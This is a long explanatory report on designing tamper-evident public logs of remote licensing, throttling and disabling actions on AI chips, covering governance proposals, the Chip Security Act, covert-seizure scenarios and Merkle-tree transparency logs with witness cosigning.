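# Tamper-evident public logs of remote commands to AI chips

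## Remote control of AI chips and the case for a public record of it

AI companies train and run their largest models on specialized processors, which they install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. A few firms design these chips and even fewer can make them, so governments can control the hardware more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Export controls already restrict who can buy the chips. Some researchers and legislators want control to continue after the sale, so that an authority could remotely stop a chip that ended up in the wrong hands. A *remote hardware action* disables AI chips, throttles them, or revokes or withholds their license to run, without requiring physical access to them.

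Whoever can control AI chips remotely could also abuse that power without attracting much notice. One safeguard would be a *public log* of every remote hardware action. An operator could add entries to the log, but nobody could remove or change one without detection. Engineers call such a record *tamper-evident*. As of late 2026, nobody appears to run a log of this kind for AI chips or to have published a complete design for one. The nearest working model comes from web security.

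### How an order would reach a chip

The *issuer* is the body that signs commands or licenses. It might be a chipmaker, a regulator or an international agency. To disable a chip, the issuer would send a signed command over a network, and a protected part of the chip would check the signature and halt the processor. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, outlines a hardened security module to do this on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) is valid and current. With such a module, the issuer might not need a stop command, because it could stop the chip by declaring the installed firmware out of date and withholding the new version.

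Throttling slows a chip without shutting it off. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe throttles that limit a single capability, such as how fast the chip moves data to and from memory, and others that limit everything at once. Even a small throttle can seriously disrupt the training of a large model, because thousands of chips work in step and a few slow ones hold back the rest.

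The *chip owner*, the company or institution operating the chips, can block a direct command by unplugging the network cable. Licensing avoids this because the chip runs only while it holds a valid permission, and stops or slows down by itself when the permission lapses. The issuer can therefore restrict the chip by no longer sending permissions.

### An operating license from request to expiry

This permission is an *operating license*, a signed, expiring file that a chip needs in order to run, or to run at full speed. It is separate from the license a company needs to export chips, though a government could tie one to the other. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a license, a meter and a throttle, which work together roughly as follows.

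The chip owner asks the issuer for a license for a particular chip. CNAS gives two reasons for the issuer to refuse: the owner acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or the user will not take part in a legally required verification process. If the issuer agrees, it writes a short file containing the chip's device number, a license number and the amount of work the chip may do. It signs the file with a private key that only the issuer holds. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which checks the signature against the matching public key. The manufacturer has put that public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so an owner cannot replace it and sign its own licenses. The chip does not need to be online for any of this, so the literature calls the scheme "offline licensing".

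The chip then starts metering its use, which it could measure in hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved. James Petrie, whose design O'Gara and colleagues draw on, favors clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, because they are easy to track and hard to fake. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a license for 3.9 quadrillion cycles runs out after 30 days of continuous work, or later if the chip is idle for part of that time. When the count reaches zero, the chip shuts down or drops to reduced capacity, and the owner has to request another license.

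A shorter license therefore gives the issuer more control over the chip. The issuer can revoke a license early only if the revocation reaches the chip, and the owner can block it by unplugging the network cable, so the issuer may find it simpler to let the license expire. A 30-day license lets the owner keep working for up to a month after the issuer turns hostile. A one-day license leaves the owner a day at most, but it also means that a day-long outage at the issuer stops every chip that depends on it.

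### What exists in late 2026

Chipmakers already ship many of the necessary features. O'Gara and colleagues point to Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers that stops a machine from starting if its firmware lacks an authentic signature, and to Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock certain functions of Intel chips. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has internal counters for operations and data traffic. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware, so an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them.

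There is no public evidence that any government licenses the operation of AI chips in this way. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and put enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to harden their chips sufficiently. Ansari repeats that range and allows another 4 years for the hardened chips to become widespread.

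Location checking is much further along than remote disabling, though people often confuse the two. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometers away, and several servers together can narrow the area. A slow reply proves little, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip that answers slowly is somewhere it shouldn't be. They worry more about an owner who extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from another country, or who rents private fiber so that a regulator assuming ordinary internet delays would think the chip is closer than it is.

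A location check does not by itself stop a chip from running. Nvidia's developer site describes the monitoring agent that customers install as read-only, and Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that Nvidia could learn from it that chips had reached China and still have no means of switching them off. The check would lead to a remote hardware action only if somebody used the result to refuse a license or send a command. O'Gara and colleagues envisage that combination, with authorities "deactivating" chips that turn up in countries under export control.

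### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has come close to mandating remote control of AI chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips, mainly to China. The early House text, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), went beyond tracking and told the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted the same clause in the Senate bill as a kill switch in effect. That overstates a duty to study, though it is a fair guess at where the study might have led.

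The clause then disappeared. By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, the drafters had added a rule about functionality. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbied for the bill, told legislators that the rule "ensures" the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, has weaker wording. It says that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

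The June text neither requires remote disabling nor expressly forbids it, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged. It also lets the department study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use and later require enhanced mechanisms, and a determined official might argue that those words cover a disabling function. The text does not apply to chips inside the United States. The department may keep a record of each exported chip, its location and its current user, but the text does not require it to record what officials do to a chip.

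The Act is not yet law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The final text had not been published, so the rule about kill switches could still change.

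### The argument over remote control

Supporters of remote control first point to smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. A smuggled chip would be nearly worthless once its license expired, even if it was well hidden. CNAS adds that governments could then restrict particular users instead of having to block whole countries, as they do now. O'Gara and colleagues consider future agreements between states on dangerous AI development, which each side would have more reason to keep if it were confident that violators would lose their computing power.

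Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, rejects the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, called built-in disabling controls a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the traffic. Researchers found flaws in the chip that outsiders could exploit. An operating license would also create a central secret worth stealing, but it does not let anyone read the owner's data, so the precedent applies only in part.

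On November 30, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run the monitoring software, which had been optional at launch. The software still cannot disable anything.

Reber objects to a switch that operates without the user's knowledge and consent. CNAS agrees that such a switch is unnecessary and proposes licenses that owners know about, mainly for data center chips. Owners would then know that the switch exists, but its use could still be secret. For example, an owner might know that a chip needs a new license every month but not why this month's license never came.

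Security engineers can defend against an outsider stealing the signing key with measures such as protected hardware for the key or a rule that several people must approve each signature. It is harder to defend against an issuer that abuses a key it rightfully holds, because every signature will be valid and every chip will obey it as designed. CNAS counts it as a point in favor that governments "need not" use the features immediately once manufacturers have built them in. The capability would then be in every new chip, available to whoever later controls the issuer.

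### Covert seizure

A *covert seizure* is one actor's secret use of remote hardware actions to take control of computing power or deny it to others. Suppose that five operators in one country run 100,000 AI chips each, all on licenses from a single agency. A small group close to the head of government controls the fifth operator and wants it to dominate. The group instructs the agency to let the licenses of two operators lapse, which stops their chips, and to issue the next two operators licenses that hold their chips to half speed. The country is now running the equivalent of 200,000 chips, and the favored operator's share has risen from a fifth to half without it acquiring any more chips. The agency tells the two stopped operators that it is reviewing their compliance and tells the two slowed operators nothing.

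The two stopped operators notice at once, as any victim of a shutdown would, because their machines have stopped. But who gave the order and on what authority, how many other owners lost capacity at the same time, and who was spared can all stay hidden. Each stopped operator sees only its own outage and a plausible letter. It could ask its competitors, but a company that has just lost its data centers has to deal with its customers and lenders first.

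Throttling is even harder to identify, because it can look like a fault. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that O'Gara and colleagues treat replacing them as a routine design requirement, and processors also slow down when they overheat. If an operator's chips were throttled to half speed, its engineers might spend days checking the cooling and cabling before anyone suspected that the license was the cause.

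### The model from web certificates

The web had a similar problem with certificates that were validly signed but false. A browser knows it has reached the real google.com because the site presents a certificate signed by one of many companies called certificate authorities. Any authority could sign a certificate for any site, and the site's owner had no reliable way to find out. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued himself hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains that somebody then used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The breach became public weeks later, after one of those users reported a browser warning, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month. Engineers at Google responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Major browsers now reject a new certificate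 unless it comes with evidence that logs have accepted it, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The analogy to AI chips is loose in two places. First, Google did not know that the false certificate existed, whereas the owner of a chip that has stopped working knows that something has happened but not who caused it or what pattern it fits. A log of remote hardware actions would have to supply that information. Second, a log can list a false certificate because someone made it, but a license that the issuer quietly declines to renew leaves no document to list, which is a problem for anyone designing such a log.

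The value of a public log of remote hardware actions depends on whether a record that anyone can read would deter people already prepared to attempt a covert seizure, and whether that record would survive once the issuer declares the action, or the reason for it, secret.

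## Deciding what the log must record

The most dependable way to stop an AI chip remotely is to refuse to renew its license, which leaves no command to record. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the owner uses it. They consider refusing renewal the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner can block a stop signal. Petrie (2025) gives the same reason in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and proposes circuits that lock themselves unless they have recently received authorization.

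In the example of the five operators, a log of commands would have no entry for the 200,000 chips whose licenses the agency let lapse.

### Logging permissions and requests

The issuer could instead log every license it grants, so that a missing license leaves a visible gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to proposing this. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that governments could deny computing power for political reasons. He wants independent auditors to have access to tamper-evident logs of every governance action, including every license issued and every "enforcement event triggered". He does not give a format for the entries or mention licenses that were requested but never granted.

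A gap in a chip's logged licenses proves little, because the owner may have sold the chip, retired it or not asked for a license. Comparing the log with a calendar of expected renewals would not show whether the issuer had withheld a license either. In both the off-switch design and the simpler one described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off, so an owner may need a new license at any hour. The log must therefore record license requests too. Owners would need to file them in the log directly, since an issuer planning a seizure would leave them out. If the issuer had to answer within, say, 24 hours, anyone could see which requests it had ignored.

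*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes another way for outsiders to see every license. A state would license its own chips from a small, known set of machines, and another state would monitor all traffic to and from those machines without being able to veto anything. The monitoring is meant to catch licenses for hidden data centers, but it would also pick up unanswered requests.

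A logged license might also never reach the chip's owner. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute the licenses a regulator approves. The regulator could then log a license that the chipmaker never passes on, and each could blame the other. If the issuer published the license itself in the log, not just a note that it exists, the owner could copy it and load it. Nobody else could use it, because it works on only one chip.

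### The other events and what they would expose

The log should record each refusal and revocation as its own entry, with the reason, so that readers can see if an issuer cuts off one company for a fault it overlooks in others. A refusal may not take effect for months if the owner has saved up licenses, so the entry should also state how much allowance the owner had left. The issuer would probably know that figure under Petrie's proposal that regulators demand signed proof that chips have used their old licenses before granting more.

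The log must record, as a number, how much each command throttles a chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects the full-chip kill switch as too drastic, since it also stops harmless work on the same system, and argues for continuous limits on chips that otherwise run at full speed. With such a control, an issuer could cut the performance of a rival's chips by 10% one month and another 10% the next, and each cut might pass for a technical fault. If entries recorded only "on" or "off", readers would see nothing wrong. The log must also record how much performance remains after a license expires. Ansari notes that in a design from the research institute RAND, chips whose licenses expire drop to 1% of their performance, so an issuer could truthfully claim that it had not switched anything off.

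Exemptions can matter as much as refusals. An agency could declare a national halt on safety grounds and then quietly exempt one operator. Petrie and colleagues discuss a permanent form of exemption, in which authorities sign particular workloads as safe and chips run them even without a license. They warn that states able to grant themselves such permissions could undermine international rules. Logging each exemption and who benefits from it would expose such favoritism.

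A firmware update can change the rules for every chip. Petrie and colleagues would require an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and would let the interval change with circumstances. Rules generally apply to everyone, so they are harder to aim at one company than licenses are, but an issuer could still do it, for instance by capping clusters at a size that only one company exceeds. The log should therefore contain the text of each rule and its expiry date. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes that several states sign each update unanimously and that a majority can extend the old one, so that no state can gain leverage by refusing to sign. Withholding a signature is also an action, so the entry should list who did not sign as well as who did.

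An issuer could also stop chips from working together while leaving every chip licensed. In one option from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each device requests permission from an outside governance system to send data to particular other devices, and receives an approval certificate with those devices' encryption keys. Without the certificates, an owner of 100,000 chips could not combine them to train a large model. The log should cover these approvals just as it covers licenses.

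Location checks could be misused in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues warn that if a chip may run only near a trusted server, whoever controls the server could shut down the chip by ignoring its signals. They suggest making the signals anonymous but concede that the controller might then ignore any signal that does not identify its sender. A server that doesn't respond creates no record, so the chip's owner would have to log the unanswered signals.

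The log should record the creation, replacement and retirement of every signing key, because these records would expose a secret transfer of the licensing power. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so whoever controls firmware updates can replace the regulator. His off-switch design prevents this by wiring the key permanently into the circuit. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key cannot unlock every chip. But anyone who destroyed every copy of a batch's private key would permanently disable that batch. Petrie treats this as an attack by an outsider, though an insider could do it more easily.

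Finally, the log should record emergency overrides, because officials facing a sudden danger will want to act before they have every approval. Gomes wants several parties to authorize any remote throttling or revocation, and wants the rules to lapse unless authorities renew them. An override entry should list the approvals that officials skipped and the date the measure ends. Readers could then spot an emergency that officials keep extending.

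### Actions that bypass the chip

A government could take computing power from a company without any remote action on the chips. Many AI companies rent their chips from a cloud provider. If a favored lab and its rival use the same provider, officials could order it to close the rival's account and give the capacity to the favored lab. Every chip would keep its license and run at full speed, and the log would show no change.

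Whether the log captures a legal order depends on who receives it. If a minister or court orders the issuer to withhold licenses, the log records the refusals, and each entry should include the order's number. If the order goes to the chip owner, the issuer may never hear of it. The same is true when officials cut a data center's electricity, seize the building or block a shipment of new chips. A hardware log cannot capture any of these actions.

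The log also would not show why a chip destroyed itself. Ansari describes designs that blow microscopic fuses when sensors detect tampering. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger that response remotely. An outsider reading the log would see only that the owner had stopped asking for licenses.

A law could require officials and cloud providers to report their orders and account closures to the same log. This would be useful because a competent seizure would probably combine several methods. However, it would depend on people obeying the law. Engineers could build a chip that rejects a license missing from the log, but not one that detects whether a cloud provider has closed a customer's account.

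### What an entry contains

There seems to be no published format for such an entry. The fields below would cover the events above. The example is an invented order that halves the speed of one operator's chips for two weeks.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and times | Entry 48,211; signed March 3, 14:05; effective March 5, 00:00 | Makes backdating harder and shows how much warning the owner had |
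| Action | Throttle to 50% of clock speed | Records partial cuts as well as shutdowns |
| Related request | Request 48,007 | Shows which request the issuer is answering |
| Issuer | National chip agency, signing key 7 | Shows who acted and with which key |
| Legal authority | Section of the statute, order number, approving official | Exposes actions with no law behind them |
| Scope | Operator C, all chips | Shows whether the action singles out one owner |
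| Duration | 14 days, then full speed unless a new entry extends it | Stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent unnoticed |
| Reason code | Overdue compliance report | Lets readers compare the treatment of different owners |
| Signatures | Agency, second approver, operator's acknowledgment | Shows who agreed and whether the owner knew |

Issuers could most easily abuse the scope field. "Facilities in the northern region" sounds neutral, but the region may contain only one company's data centers. The issuer should have to identify every affected owner.

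Reason codes help only if they come from a fixed list. If 40 operators have overdue reports and the agency throttles only one, readers can ask why. With free text, the agency could describe each case as unique. Even with a fixed list, the agency could use a "national security" code in place of any other, though hiding an entry's content on security grounds is a separate problem.

Signatures are harder to interpret when there are several issuers. To limit the damage from a leaked key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, to sign each license. One regulator could then contribute to a shutdown by declining to sign. *International Security Applications* instead considers letting a chip run with a license from any one of several major states, so that it stops only if all of them refuse. One state's refusal would then not mean that the chip had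 stopped, so readers of the log would have to check every state's entries.

Routine licenses could have much shorter entries, but they should include the license number. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip accepts a license only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. An issuer could give one license the highest possible number, and after using it the chip would reject every later license. The checks that Petrie lists would not prevent this, but anyone reading the log would notice the jump in license numbers.

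### Two billion licenses a day

Petrie's off-switch paper shows how quickly entries could pile up. It spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip, and each block controls some essential function and needs its own license. To get one, a block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a license that is valid for that number alone, so that nobody can reuse an old license. In a footnote, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, 1 million chips and two licenses per block per day:

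1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion licenses a day

(His total for five years, 36 trillion, fits 10,000 blocks per chip. With 1,000 blocks it would be about 3.65 trillion.)

Suppose the log has one entry per license and each entry takes 200 bytes, roughly enough for the random number, a signature and a few labels. The log would grow by 400 gigabytes a day. The issuer could afford to store that, but the log exists for outsiders to read, and an outsider with a 100-megabit connection would need about nine hours to download each day's entries.

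Suppose that 200 owners hold the million chips and the issuer publishes one entry per owner per day, giving the total number of licenses. The log shrinks by a factor of 10 million, to 200 entries a day. But the totals can hide a shutdown. An owner with 100,000 chips normally receives 200 million licenses a day. If the issuer withholds the licenses for one block on every chip, the total falls by only 0.1%, to 199.8 million. Yet Petrie expects a chip with any broken part to produce faulty results, so the owner may have no usable chips.

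The total also does not show when licenses arrive. If the second license of the day arrives six hours late, the chips sit idle for six hours but the total stays the same. The issuer could pad the total by signing licenses for random numbers that no chip generated.

A better batched entry would count the chips that held a full set of licenses during each hour of the day. It could also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the complete list of licenses. The owner would receive the list and, if it was incomplete, could publish it for anyone to check against the fingerprint. But outsiders would depend on the owner to speak up, and an owner under government pressure might not. The owner also could no longer copy a license straight from the log.

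One entry per chip per day would avoid much of this. Each entry could list the hours in which the chip was fully licensed, and a million entries of 200 bytes come to 200 megabytes, which a laptop can handle. With the firmware design and monthly licenses, there would be only about 33,000 licenses a day. Volume is therefore a weak reason to combine a whole company's chips into one entry, and confidentiality is a stronger one.

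### Who owns how many chips

If the log listed every chip and its owner, it would reveal every company's chip inventory. Competitors could then estimate how large a model each company could train. They could also learn how heavily each company used its chips, because each license allows a fixed amount of use, so a chip that runs nonstop needs new licenses twice as often as one that runs half the time. A sudden rise in license requests would suggest that a large training run had begun.

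Petrie and colleagues' proposal grew out of an earlier vision in which no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. They gave that up as impractical for early versions, partly because physical inspections require a register of owners and locations. But the register can stay with the inspectors, and the public log could identify chips by pseudonym. Each pseudonym would need to be tied to its chip by something more secure than a serial number, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers too weak against deliberate cheating. It suggests a private key inside the chip or a "physical unclonable function", a fingerprint created by tiny manufacturing variations. An owner could then prove that a pseudonymous entry referred to its own chip.

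Pseudonyms protect large owners poorly. If 100,000 pseudonyms renew together every day, only a few companies could be behind them. The issuer could assign new pseudonyms each month, but then outsiders could not follow how it treated one owner over time. Pseudonyms would also hide that the slowed chips belong to the favored operator's rivals, the most revealing fact about a covert seizure.

Percentages look like a better compromise. The issuer would name each large owner and publish the average speed its licenses allow across all its registered chips, as a percentage of full speed. In the five-operator example, readers would see two operators fall from 100% to zero, two fall to 50% and one stay at 100%, but they would not learn how many chips any of them had.

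The issuer could cheat by removing the stopped chips from the register, which would push the average back up, so a removal should require the owner's signature. Percentages also don't show whether a cut affected 100 chips or 100,000, but the issuer could put owners in broad size bands to indicate the scale. The log could leave out the smallest owners, since a seizure would have to involve large clusters to matter. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar exemption from their checks on who holds which chips.

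Exact chip counts could be published after a delay. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a set delay before regulators can access logs of what companies run on their chips, so that developers worry less about leaking their latest secrets. A year-old chip count would be of limited use to a competitor, but a court could still use it to work out how much computing power had changed hands. The percentages would have to be published sooner, because a seizure might succeed within weeks.

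## Building a log that cannot be quietly rewritten

If the agency in the five-operator example had logged its order to halve operator C's speed in an ordinary database, and a journalist started asking about it a month later, the agency could change the entry to a routine license in a few seconds. Engineers cannot stop someone who controls a computer from changing the records on it, as Crosby and Wallach conceded in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), but they can make the change obvious to anyone who looked at the log earlier.

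### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, the usual hash function for these logs, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, as a chip does with the signature on its license, so the signer cannot plausibly disown a signed statement.

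With these tools, an operator could publish a signed hash of the whole log every day. Changing an old entry would change the hash, but a reader who wanted to check one entry would have to download the whole log. Some earlier designs chained each entry to the one before it, which had the same drawback. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a chain of 80 million events contained a particular one might take 800 megabytes. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes because it used a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every entry below it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified the first web certificate logs around essentially the same tree.

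### A tree of eight entries

A toy version is small enough to work out by hand. Take a log with eight entries, in which entry 3 is the order to throttle operator C and the rest are routine licenses. Suppose that the hashes of the entries are 12, 45, 7, 30, 88, 19, 64 and 50. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first pair, 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which leaves a remainder of 60. Combining neighbors in this way, level by level, gives the whole tree:

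```
Top hash                           31
Fours                  51                      38
Pairs            60          37           9          57
Entry hashes  12    45     7    30    88    19    64    50
Entry         #1    #2    #3    #4    #5    #6    #7    #8
```

The log's operator then signs a statement that the log has eight entries and a top hash of 31. This is a *signed tree head*, which newer specifications call a checkpoint. Real logs use SHA-256 instead of the toy sum. They also put one marker in front of entries and another in front of pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

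### Proving that an entry is there

Operator C has a copy of entry 3 and wants to know whether the log contains it. The log's operator sends C an *inclusion proof* made up of three hashes: 30, 60 and 38. C hashes its copy and gets 7. It combines 7 with 30 to get 37, then 60 with 37 to get 51, then 51 with 38 to get 31. This matches the signed tree head, so C knows the log contains the entry without having seen the other seven entries.

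Suppose the agency, which runs the log, alters entry 3 and the new version hashes to 70. A reader who checks the altered entry against the same tree head computes 32, then 16, then 23. The signed value is 31, so the inclusion check fails at the final comparison.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The agency could make an inclusion proof for the altered entry pass by recomputing the tree above that entry and signing a new head with a top hash of 23. A reader needs an older tree head to catch the change.

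Suppose that a newspaper saved one when the log had only six entries. At that point the right half of the tree held just entries 5 and 6, so the top hash was 51 combined with 9, which is 22. For an honest log, the operator can send the newspaper a *consistency proof* made up of 51, 9 and 57. The newspaper uses these to rebuild both heads:

- 51 with 9 gives 22, which matches the head it saved.
- 9 with 57 gives 38, and 51 with 38 gives 31, which matches the new head.

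In both calculations, 51 stands for entries 1 to 4 and 9 stands for entries 5 and 6, so those six entries are the same in both versions of the log.

After the alteration, the hash for entries 1 to 4 is 16. If the agency sends 16, the newspaper gets the right new head, 23, but gets 14 instead of 22 for the old head. If the agency sends the original 51, the old head matches, but the new head comes out as 31 instead of 23. Either way, one check fails. With two-digit numbers, the agency could search for other values that pass both checks, but with 32-byte hashes the search would take too long to be practical.

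The newspaper could detect the alteration only because it had kept one short signed statement. Someone who first looked at the log after the alteration would find nothing wrong. Crosby and Wallach make checking a condition of the whole method, because an operator that knows nobody will check an event can tamper with that event undetected.

### How large the proofs are

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one 32-byte hash. A proof for a log of N entries therefore contains about log₂(N) hashes, rounded up.

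| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 2 billion | 31 | 992 bytes |
| 730 billion (a year at 2 billion a day) | 40 | 1,280 bytes |

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling that replaced the 2013 one, gives the maximum size of a consistency proof as one hash more than this. Proof size is therefore no obstacle, even for a log that records every license for every part of every chip.

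### What the proofs leave out

These hash checks cannot show whether an entry is true. If the agency throttles an operator that filed on time and gives "overdue compliance report" as its reason, the false reason hashes as well as a true one would. Someone still has to read the entries, but *Transparency Logs*, from Transparency.dev, a community site for people who build such systems, warns that users often check that the log's operator is running it correctly and forget to check the entries for signs of malice.

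The proofs also cannot show that the issuer logged every action. If chips rejected any license without an inclusion proof, the issuer would have to log its licenses, but it could still leave out actions that need no license.

Finally, the proofs do not show that everyone sees the same log. Suppose the log again has six entries. The agency adds an order to throttle operator C as entry 7, because C's chips might not obey an unlogged order. It signs a tree head for this version and gives it only to C. It then gives everyone else a version in which entry 7 is a routine license, with its own signed head. Each version correctly extends the same six entries, so every inclusion and consistency proof passes in both. This is a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can do this, and say that readers must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until there is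 a remedy.

### Comparing tree heads

The agency can never merge the two versions, because each contains an entry that the other lacks. It has to keep C from comparing tree heads with other readers for as long as the log exists. If C ever shows its tree head to another reader, they will have two signed statements giving different top hashes for the same size of log, and they can see that the agency lied without trusting anyone else.

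Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers automatically pass tree heads to one another through a gossip protocol. Not everyone has to check every head, as long as someone checks each one. The operator could also publish each head where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

Gossip is slow, and it relies on the victim to take part. A company that has just lost half its computing power may not think to exchange tree heads with others, and a chip cut off from the internet cannot. A tree head that somebody had already compared would help in both cases.

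### Witnesses

A *witness* is an independent party that countersigns a tree head after checking that the log has only grown. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) proposed having large, diverse groups do this for the internet's critical authorities, because hackers, criminals or spy agencies could use an authority's secret keys without anyone noticing. Chip licenses face a similar danger.

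*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a current open specification, describes how a witness checks and signs a log's new tree head. The log's operator signs the head and sends it to each witness, with a consistency proof from the last head the witness signed. The witness checks the operator's signature, checks that the proof starts from the size in its own records, and then checks the proof. If the log has not grown, the top hash must be identical to the old one. The witness then saves the new head and replies with its own dated signature. It must compare the sizes and save the head in one uninterrupted step, because otherwise two requests arriving together could leave it with the smaller log's head saved.

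A witness only has to remember one tree head per log, so it can serve many logs with little storage. It never needs to see the entries, so a foreign witness would learn how many the log has and little else. That limit could matter to a government that wants to keep some entries secret. It also means that a countersignature gives no assurance about the entries themselves. The companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines a countersignature as a statement that the signed version of the log was the largest consistent one the witness had seen at the time.

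The date on the signature prevents a simpler trick, showing readers a genuine but old tree head. If the agency kept showing the head from two weeks ago, readers would miss everything it had done since. Checking the date is easy to overlook. Valsorda, an engineer who works on these systems, left the check out of the original code for his tutorial *Building a Transparent Keyserver* and later added it in about 15 lines.

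### How many witnesses would have to collude

Suppose that there are n witnesses and that readers accept any tree head with signatures from at least k of them. To maintain a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting heads, or 2k in total. An honest witness will sign only one of the two, while a colluding witness will sign both. With c colluders, the operator can collect at most

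2c + (n − c) = n + c

signatures. It therefore needs n + c to be at least 2k, which means that c must be at least 2k − n.

A high k makes the log easier to stall, because the log cannot publish a new head if more than n − k witnesses refuse to sign or are offline. With 10 witnesses, the two numbers are as follows.

| Signatures required | Colluders needed for a split view | Refusals needed to halt the log |
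|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

Accepting a log head signed by any 3 of 10 witnesses gives a chip no protection by itself, because the operator can show one version of the log to three honest witnesses and another to three others. A designer might still want this rule so that a few broken witnesses do not stop a data center. In a Hacker News thread that noident started, a commenter called agwa pointed out that readers of the log would then need heads with at least 8 of the 10 signatures. Any 8 witnesses must include at least one of the 3 whose signatures the chip accepted, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. That overlap may be a single witness, so one colluder there could defeat the check by signing both versions. Readers also have no standard way to collect the extra signatures, which the witness protocol lists as an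 open problem.

For a log of remote hardware actions, a threshold of 7 of 10 witnesses looks like the best compromise, because it takes four witnesses either to fake the log or to halt it.

### Putting witnesses beyond one government's reach

The most likely attacker is a government, or a group inside one, which can order any witness on its territory to sign. Under the 7 of 10 rule, no government should have power over more than three witnesses, so the 10 must be spread over at least four countries. Two allied governments with three witnesses each could still compromise the log together. With one witness per country, four governments would have to cooperate. Including rivals would help, because a state that has an interest in exposing the issuer's government is unlikely to help it hide a rewrite. A rival might refuse to sign out of spite, but three such refusals would not stop the log.

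A government could press the company that owns a witness, the staff who run it or the cloud provider that stores its key, so the country where its computer is located is only part of the risk. A Transparency.dev post about ArmoredWitness, a network of witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, counts the team as a single "reputational unit" and says that such networks need more independent units behind them. A designer who counted machines instead of independent units would overestimate the protection.

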